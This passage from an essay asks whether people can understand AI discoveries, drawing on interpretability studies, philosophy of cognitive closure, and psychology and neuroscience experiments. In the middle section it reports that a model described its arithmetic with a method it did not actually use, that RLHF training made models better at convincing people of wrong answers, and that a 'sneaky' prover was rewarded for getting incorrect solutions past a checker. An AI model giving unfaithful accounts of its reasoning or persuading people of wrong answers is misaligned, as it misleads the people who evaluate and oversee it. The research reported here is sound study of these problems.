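For each possible answer c, the network computed the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is largest, at 1, when c is correct. On a single circle, a neighbouring wrong answer would still score 0.998. The network therefore added up the scores from several circles, on which the numbers advance by different steps, because a wrong answer might score well on one circle but not on all of them.

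Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network. Its performance collapsed without the parts their explanation relied on, but it still worked without the rest. The result is one of the clearest successes of mechanistic interpretability. It was also a favourable case, because the network was tiny, the researchers knew what it was computing, and the mathematics was centuries old.

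Even here, an explanation for one network may be wrong for another. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with a slightly different design can learn a different method for the same sums. Someone who looked only at the answers could not tell the two methods apart.

Researchers have since looked inside networks trained on scientific data. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou examined a model trained on protein sequences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. Many features matched known biology, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules. Others were active in consistent places but matched no existing label. One of the familiar features helped them find a motif missing from a protein's database entry,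 and another database confirmed that the protein contains it.

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They concluded that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Fragment length is easy to understand and measure, so other researchers can test whether it is linked to Alzheimer's without using the model. The finding doesn't yet explain why the disease would affect fragment length.

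### Which internal states can be put into words

Language models are much larger, but they have the advantage of already using words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes two recent methods for finding out how much of a model's activity people can read. One, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activations into a written description, then tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description keeps.

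A good reconstruction doesn't prove that people have understood the description, because the text could carry information in a form that only a network would pick up, as with the strange synonyms for trained words.

The other method, the Jacobian lens, finds patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. These patterns, together called *J-space*, occupy only part of the model's activity. A pattern outside J-space could represent something familiar that has little influence on the model's words, so it isn't necessarily beyond human understanding.

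Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They argue that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. This is mathematically true if a model's activations can vary continuously, because the ways of dividing up a continuous space, unlike finite descriptions, can't all be listed in order. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so every distinction in an actual model has a finite description, though it may be far too long for people to understand.

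Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether trained models contain such distinctions. They separate identifying a distinction from interpreting it. Researchers might locate a pattern in a model, switch it on and off, and predict what the model will do, without being able to say what the pattern means. They would know how to use the pattern, much as doctors know how to use metformin without fully understanding how it works.

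### Explanations that satisfy people and are wrong

A model may not describe its own workings accurately when asked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

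Every step in that explanation is correct arithmetic, but the model didn't reach its answer that way. This hardly matters to someone learning addition, because the school method works, but it matters more to a scientist who wants to know what an opaque model has found. The model could give a textbook account that fits its answer, while its real method relies on something new or on a flaw in the data.

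Training models to be convincing can also make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained to give answers that people rate highly. On difficult reading questions and programming tasks, the training made the models better at persuading people that they were right but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people with limited time approved rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

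A group at OpenAI tried to train for clarity instead. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues had a large model write solutions to school mathematics problems, which a much smaller model then checked. They trained the system in rounds:

- The small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- In its "helpful" role, the large model earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
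- In its "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

The verifier practised catching subtle mistakes on the sneaky solutions, which pushed the helpful solutions towards a form that was easy to check. No people took part in the training, but as it went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. They also became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same procedure produced a model that was better at fooling them.

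When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. But its accuracy improved about twice as much as it did with training for legibility. The researchers call this gap in accuracy the "legibility tax".

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to make a model's solutions easier to check without making them less accurate. One model is trained to find the right answer, and a separate "translator" is trained to rewrite its solution so that a weaker model can check it. It is hard to ensure that the translation is faithful, because the translator could find its own, simpler argument for the same answer. That might be an improvement in mathematics, but it would misrepresent how the first model reached the answer.

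Work on legibility has also used problems that people can solve and answers they can check. A reader might follow every step of a solution and still see the result as a coincidence, as with the algebraic proof about sums of two squares. Training a model to help people see why something is true would need a different reward, based on how well they then solve new problems. The chess study measured this, but testing 13 concepts took hours of work by world champions.

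## Whether the human brain sets a limit

The grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero's puzzles, but the experiment was too short to show whether the ideas they missed were hard or impossible for them. Some philosophers think the human mind, by its nature, cannot grasp certain truths or theories, however good the teaching. They call this limit *cognitive closure*.

### The rat in the maze

The best-known argument for closure compares people with other animals. The linguist Noam Chomsky uses the example of a rat in a maze based on prime numbers. Suppose the junctions are numbered, and the rat must turn right at every prime and left everywhere else to reach the food. With enough training, it might memorise the first ten turns. At junction 11 it could only guess, because it has no concept of a prime number, and more practice on the first ten would not give it one. People are animals too,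 so presumably some problems are beyond them in the same way.

Chomsky divides the questions that science hasn't answered into *problems*, which people have the abilities to solve, and *mysteries*, which they don't. He thinks that whatever gives people their abilities also limits them. A child can learn a language from a few years of scattered examples because the human brain favours some kinds of grammar from the start, and the same bias makes other kinds very hard to learn. He argued in 2009 that an intelligence without limits would have no internal structure, and so could achieve nothing by inquiry.

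Chomsky also thinks scientists have already encountered a mystery, which is how gravity acts across empty space. In his account, when Newton couldn't explain it, scientists gradually stopped trying to understand the world itself and settled for theories they could understand.

Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that any mind must have some built-in ways of forming concepts, and that these can't produce every concept. There would then be thoughts people can't have, just as there are thoughts a spider can't have. He thought this followed from nearly every theory of the mind, including those that treat people as general-purpose learners.

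Chomsky's and Fodor's arguments make it likely that some truths are beyond human understanding. But neither of them identifies which, even roughly, and an AI system may never produce any of those truths. Judging whether people could understand an AI's discoveries requires knowing roughly where human understanding ends.

### McGinn on consciousness

Colin McGinn claimed that people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he assumes that some property of the brain, which he calls P, explains it. People can look for P in two ways. They can attend to their own experience, where they learn what pain is like but nothing about the brain. Or they can study the brain through the senses and with instruments, where they find cells and chemicals arranged in space but never an experience.

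Scientists often infer things they can't observe, so McGinn also needs to rule out that people could infer P. He argues that people introduce a new concept only to explain what they have observed, and that explaining observations of the brain will only ever require more physical concepts. He also thinks people form concepts of unobservable things by analogy with things they can perceive, as when they picture molecules as very small objects. He concludes that P exists and is a natural property, but that people can't form the concept of it.

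Quantum mechanics casts doubt on McGinn's claim about analogy. Schrödinger's wave function, ψ, resembles nothing anyone has perceived, yet physicists arrived at it. McGinn could answer that ψ still explains only physical observations, and this part of his argument is harder to dismiss.

Even if McGinn is right, his argument doesn't cover prime numbers, crystals or the motion of fluids. His other candidates for closure are old philosophical problems such as free will and the nature of the self. To argue in the same way that people can't understand a machine's discovery, someone would have to list every way people could form the concepts it requires and show that each one fails. Nobody has done this for any result in science or mathematics.

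### Universal explainers

David Deutsch argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he says that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He regards the idea that part of the world is beyond human explanation as no better than belief in the supernatural.

Part of Deutsch's case comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. Brains obey the laws of physics, which a universal computer can simulate, so whatever goes on in the mind of an alien or a machine is also a program. A person with pencil and paper can follow the steps of any program. Deutsch concludes that minds able to do this can differ only in speed, memory and the programs they are running, and that people can get more speed and memory by building computers.

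What rats can't learn is weak evidence about what people can't learn, because language and writing let people take in ideas that they would not have come up with. No other animal seems to have anything comparable. Nobody can tell a rat what a prime number is, but a person who has never heard of primes can learn in a few minutes to test a number by trying to divide it by smaller ones, and will soon discover that 91 is not prime because it is 7 × 13.

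Like Hassabis's comparison of the brain to a Turing machine, this argument is weakest at the step from running a program to understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to arrange symbols into answers, which he passes out. The answers make sense to Chinese readers, but he doesn't understand them.

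Many philosophers reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. That may be true, but the man still doesn't understand it. Similarly, if he were running the program of an AI scientist, the system might understand a new theory of matter while he understood only how to look up rules.

He would also never finish. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, does about two billion additions and multiplications for each word it produces. He would need 63 years to work out the first word if he did one a second without sleep.

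Deutsch could answer that the man is free to stop and study the rule book until he works out what the symbols mean. A scientist would do the same, and the man might succeed, but the theory of computation doesn't guarantee it. The theory implies only that he can follow any rule book, while Deutsch's argument requires that he can learn what any rule book is about. Learning Chinese would change his brain much more than following the rules does, and whether a brain can change in every way that some theory might require is partly a question of biology.

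### Minds with tools

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that biology constrains human thought but denies that closure follows. He thinks the argument for closure contains two confusions. The first is between a representation and the thing it represents. Human eyes respond to a narrow band of light, for example, but people have learned a great deal about X-rays by other means. The second is between what a mind can do alone and what it can do with help, such as writing, instruments and other people.

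The four-dimensional cube shows how much help can achieve. Nobody can picture one. But a point that slides along traces out a line, a line that slides sideways traces out a square, and a square that slides traces out a cube. Each slide leaves a copy of the shape at both ends, so the number of corners doubles. The edges double too, and each corner also traces out a new edge as it moves:

| Dimensions | Corners | Edges |
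|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 |

Anyone who has followed this can explain why a four-dimensional cube has 32 edges and work out that a five-dimensional one has 80. They understand the count by any reasonable test, although they can't picture either cube. So being unable to picture something is weak evidence that people can't understand it.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, use a similar distinction against McGinn. People are *representationally* closed to a theory if they have no means of stating it, and *psychologically* closed to it if they can state it but can't grasp it intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's reasons support at most psychological closure, so scientists might still arrive at the true theory of consciousness, even if it never made intuitive sense to anyone.

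This may be a good answer to McGinn, but it does little to address the worry that people won't understand AI's discoveries. A theory that people can write down, test and use but can't understand is an opaque discovery. Vlerick and Boudry defend the reach of science, but science in their sense could keep advancing after people stopped understanding it.

The physicist David Wolpert (2022) thinks even the reach of science is in doubt. A single-celled paramecium can't answer questions or even conceive of what a question is. Wolpert asks whether something might be as far beyond people as questions are beyond the paramecium. Human mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols. Their success in describing the world doesn't show that they can describe all of it, because people couldn't conceive of a part that they missed completely.

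Wolpert's doubt is almost impossible to refute. Its strongest form doesn't apply to the discoveries of present AI systems, because these systems are digital computers and everything they produce is also a finite string of symbols. A milder form does apply, because a machine could print a correct answer to a question that nobody has yet thought to ask, and its readers would have to work out the question first.

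### How many things a person can consider together

Psychologists can measure some limits of the unaided mind. Graeme Halford and colleagues, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), tested how many variables people can consider at once. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, because they needed a task that people could not break into easier pieces.

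Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points in men and four in women. This is an interaction between two variables, the drug and the patient's sex. If the six-point gap between the sexes holds in the young but shrinks to one point in the old, age is a third variable. If age changes the gap only in smokers, smoking is a fourth, and if it does so only in smokers who drink coffee, coffee is a fifth.

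Halford and colleagues asked academics to interpret graphs of interactions between variables. The academics were used to this kind of data, but they were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The university warns that workers faced with too many variables may simplify the task and so make the wrong decision.

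The limit applies to what people can hold in mind, and it is much less severe when they work on paper. Five variables that each take two values have 32 combinations, so the data are 32 numbers, one for each combination. Subtracting them in pairs leaves 16 numbers, subtracting those in pairs leaves eight, and after 31 subtractions a single number remains, which measures the five-way interaction. A patient teenager could do the arithmetic, but it would be hard to say in words what the final number means, and harder still to use it to predict anything.

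Experts get around the limit mostly by learning to group information into chunks, as physicists do with the ten equations of general relativity. Halford's participants could not do this because the variables were new to them and the task was designed to make chunking difficult.

Grouping might also fail for a real subject. If a trait depended on 20 genes that each came in two versions, and every gene altered the effect of all the others, there would be more than a million combinations and no useful way to group them. People could store the results in a table and look up any case, but they would have little hope of understanding the trait as a whole. Halford's results suggest that they would struggle even with far fewer genes.

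### Teaching monkeys new patterns of brain activity

Learning depends on changes in the brain, and *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) reports a direct test of which changes come easily. The researchers recorded from the part of the brain that controls arm movements in two monkeys. Electrodes picked up about 90 signals, each from one or more nerve cells, and a computer converted them into the movement of a cursor on a screen. The monkeys had to move the cursor to one of eight targets by changing their brain activity, and they hardly moved their arms.

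The signals don't vary independently, because the cells are connected. Imagine only three cells, A, B and C, where A and B always fire at the same rate because they receive the same input. Suppose a strong signal from A and B moves the cursor right. The experimenters could change the rules in two ways:

- They could make C move the cursor right. The monkey can already fire C strongly, so it only has to learn a new use for an old pattern.
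- They could make the cursor move right when A fires faster than B. The monkey never produces this pattern, so it has to learn a new one.

Sadtler and colleagues did this with the real signals, which mostly varied in about ten independent ways rather than 90. When the new rule called for old patterns, the monkeys regained good control of the cursor within a session of a few hundred attempts, but their performance stayed poor when it called for new patterns. The researchers made sure that both kinds of rule were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes from individual signals. When they restored the original rule, the monkeys that had learned to reuse old patterns were briefly clumsy with it, a sign that they had learned the new rule. The monkeys showed no such clumsiness after sessions that called for new patterns.

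A follow-up experiment led by Emily Oby gave monkeys more time, letting them practise over several days with some coaching. Oby again recorded about 90 signals and chose rules for moving the cursor that the animals' existing patterns of brain activity could not satisfy. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes When Mastering a New Skill* quotes her colleague Aaron Batista as saying that after a week the animal could control the cursor. New patterns of activity had appeared in its brain, and the researchers showed that these patterns moved the cursor.

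The coaching may have been essential. A computer model in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* suggests that a network needs intermediate steps to produce patterns outside its usual range. Physics students likewise learn tensors only after a series of easier courses.

The order in which patterns of brain activity follow one another also seems hard to change. In a later experiment, Oby and colleagues challenged monkeys to alter this natural order. In her commentary on the results, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) says that the order cannot change rapidly. She compares this to practising a tennis serve for hours and no longer getting better.

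### What the monkeys can tell us about theories

Based on the first experiment, Batista told NICHD, the American health institute that helped fund it, that the brain seems to constrain "the speed with which we learn new things". The two studies together support this. Monkeys that looked incapable of a task after a few hours might have managed it after a week, so failure over a short period is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

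The experiments do not show that practice will eventually produce every pattern. The animals in the second study learned the rules they were given, but there may be other rules that no amount of coaching would teach. Both studies also concern a small patch of the brain that controls movement. Nobody knows which patterns of activity a person needs in order to understand a theory, or whether two people who understand the same theory have any such pattern in common. People can also use notes to help them understand a theory, which monkeys can't do.

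Sadtler and colleagues speculate that recombining familiar ideas might only require patterns of neural activity that the brain already produces, while a truly new idea might require patterns outside them. If so, people should find machine discoveries that recombine known concepts much easier to learn than discoveries built on new ones. The machine-written proofs and machine-designed experiments don't test this prediction, because people have hardly tried to learn discoveries built on new concepts.

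### Four separate limits

People who say that a discovery is beyond human understanding may mean any of four things:

- *Concepts.* It requires an idea that no human mind can form.
- *Parts.* A person would have to consider too many things at once.
- *Time.* Nobody lives long enough to learn it.
- *People.* It is too big for one person, and a group can't share it out.

Only the limit on concepts is cognitive closure in the strict sense. The other limits depend on how long the discovery is, how well somebody has explained it and how many people want to learn it. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) argues that studying the natural limits of human mathematics requires estimating both what people are capable of and how complex the mathematics is.

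People can have a concept without having a word for it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. English has only one, but English speakers can see the difference and quickly learn the Russian words. Pierucci and colleagues also discuss other researchers' work on "alien" science, meaning ideas that make sense but that no existing research community would be likely to think of. People could still understand such ideas once they heard them, unlike the distinctions Pierucci and colleagues hope to find inside models, for which humans have no concept.

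The limit on time is easier to calculate. At five seconds a line, reading the original Riemann proof once would take about 23,600 hours, or about 12 working years of 2,000 hours each. Someone who did nothing else for a 40-year career could read about 58 million lines, so nobody could finish a longer proof. But a shorter argument may remove the limit, as Anthropic's compact version of the Riemann proof showed.

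Delay can also do permanent damage. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may need to solve one problem to maintain the conditions for working on others. If they take too long to find the solution, they may never find it. For example, a society that let its mathematics departments close because machines were better at proving theorems might later be unable to understand one of the machines' proofs.

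### A proof that nobody knows all of

When one person doesn't have enough time, more people can share the work, as mathematicians did to classify the finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a set of symmetries that can be carried out one after another. The six rotations of a regular hexagon form a group, which mathematicians can break down into a group of two and a group of three, much as 6 = 2 × 3. The five rotations of a regular pentagon form a group that can't be broken down. Groups like this are called simple, and every finite group is built from them.

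The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. It consists of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. A student can understand the list, and mathematicians often use it to prove other theorems by checking each kind of group in turn. The proof that the list is complete is harder to understand because it is spread over several hundred articles, mostly from the 1950s to the 1980s.

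Probably no one has ever known the whole proof in detail. Mathematicians can divide it among themselves because each part relies only on the conclusions of the others. An expert on one class of groups needs to know what the other experts proved, which may take a page to state, but not how they proved it.

Mathematicians who rely on each other to check parts of a long proof can miss a gap. Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished, but the part on quasithin groups existed only as an incomplete manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages. For some 20 years, most mathematicians had relied on a theorem whose proof was incomplete, each trusting that somebody else had dealt with the missing part. A formal check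 in Lean would have exposed the gap at once.

The experts are also getting old. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a shorter and more orderly version of the proof, partly so that younger mathematicians could learn it, and others have continued the work since Gorenstein died in 1992. If nobody new learned the subject, the articles would still be in libraries, but mathematicians would no longer understand the proof.

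Sharing a problem among people works badly when its parts are closely connected. Splitting Halford's hardest graphs among five people would not help much, because the pattern involves all five variables and no one person would see it. Sharing is also useless when the parts contain nothing to understand. The proof about Pythagorean triples would fill about four trillion lines of 50 characters. If everyone on earth read a share of it at five seconds a line, they would finish in about 42 minutes, but none of them would understand any better why the colouring fails at 7,825.

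A group can therefore share understanding only if each member understands a part worth knowing and someone can explain how the parts fit together. The classification meets both conditions, but an AI's theory might meet neither.

### Not yet, or never

In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never know. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to find it from the colours missing from a star's light. David Hilbert told the story in a 1930 lecture that *Visibility Theory* (2026) quotes at length. Hilbert thought Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because none exist.

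One failed prediction can't support that conclusion. The day before Hilbert spoke, Kurt Gödel had announced in the same city that if the usual systems of axioms are consistent, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Gödel's result applies equally to people and machines working from the same axioms, so it doesn't show a limit specific to human minds. But it does show that mathematicians can't assume every question has an answer they could prove.

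A prediction that people will never understand a theory can be proved wrong if they come to understand it, but it can't be confirmed, because they might still understand it later. The history of such predictions therefore contains only failures and open cases, and it would look like this even if many of them were true.

A rat that has only begun to learn an ordinary maze makes wrong turns, and so does a rat in the prime-number maze, which it can never learn. Neither rat can tell which maze it is in. Similarly, a student who still can't follow a machine's theory after five years can't tell whether more study would help or the theory is beyond them.

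Progress is the best clue to whether people can come to understand a theory. If they understand more of it each year and can use what they understand to make correct predictions about the rest, they have reason to carry on. A lack of progress is harder to interpret. The monkeys in the first experiment made almost no progress in a session, but a week with some coaching was enough for the animals in the second. Confidence is not a reliable guide either, since Einstein was confident but wrong about the Schwarzschild radius.

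Unlike the monkeys, the experimenters could predict which rules would be hard, because they had recorded the brain's usual patterns. Nobody can yet predict how hard a particular theory will be for a particular person. An AI system that had taught thousands of people might become good at predicting which ideas they would master. People could check its predictions of success, but if it predicted that they would never understand something, they could check only by trying, and they might give up because they believed the prediction.
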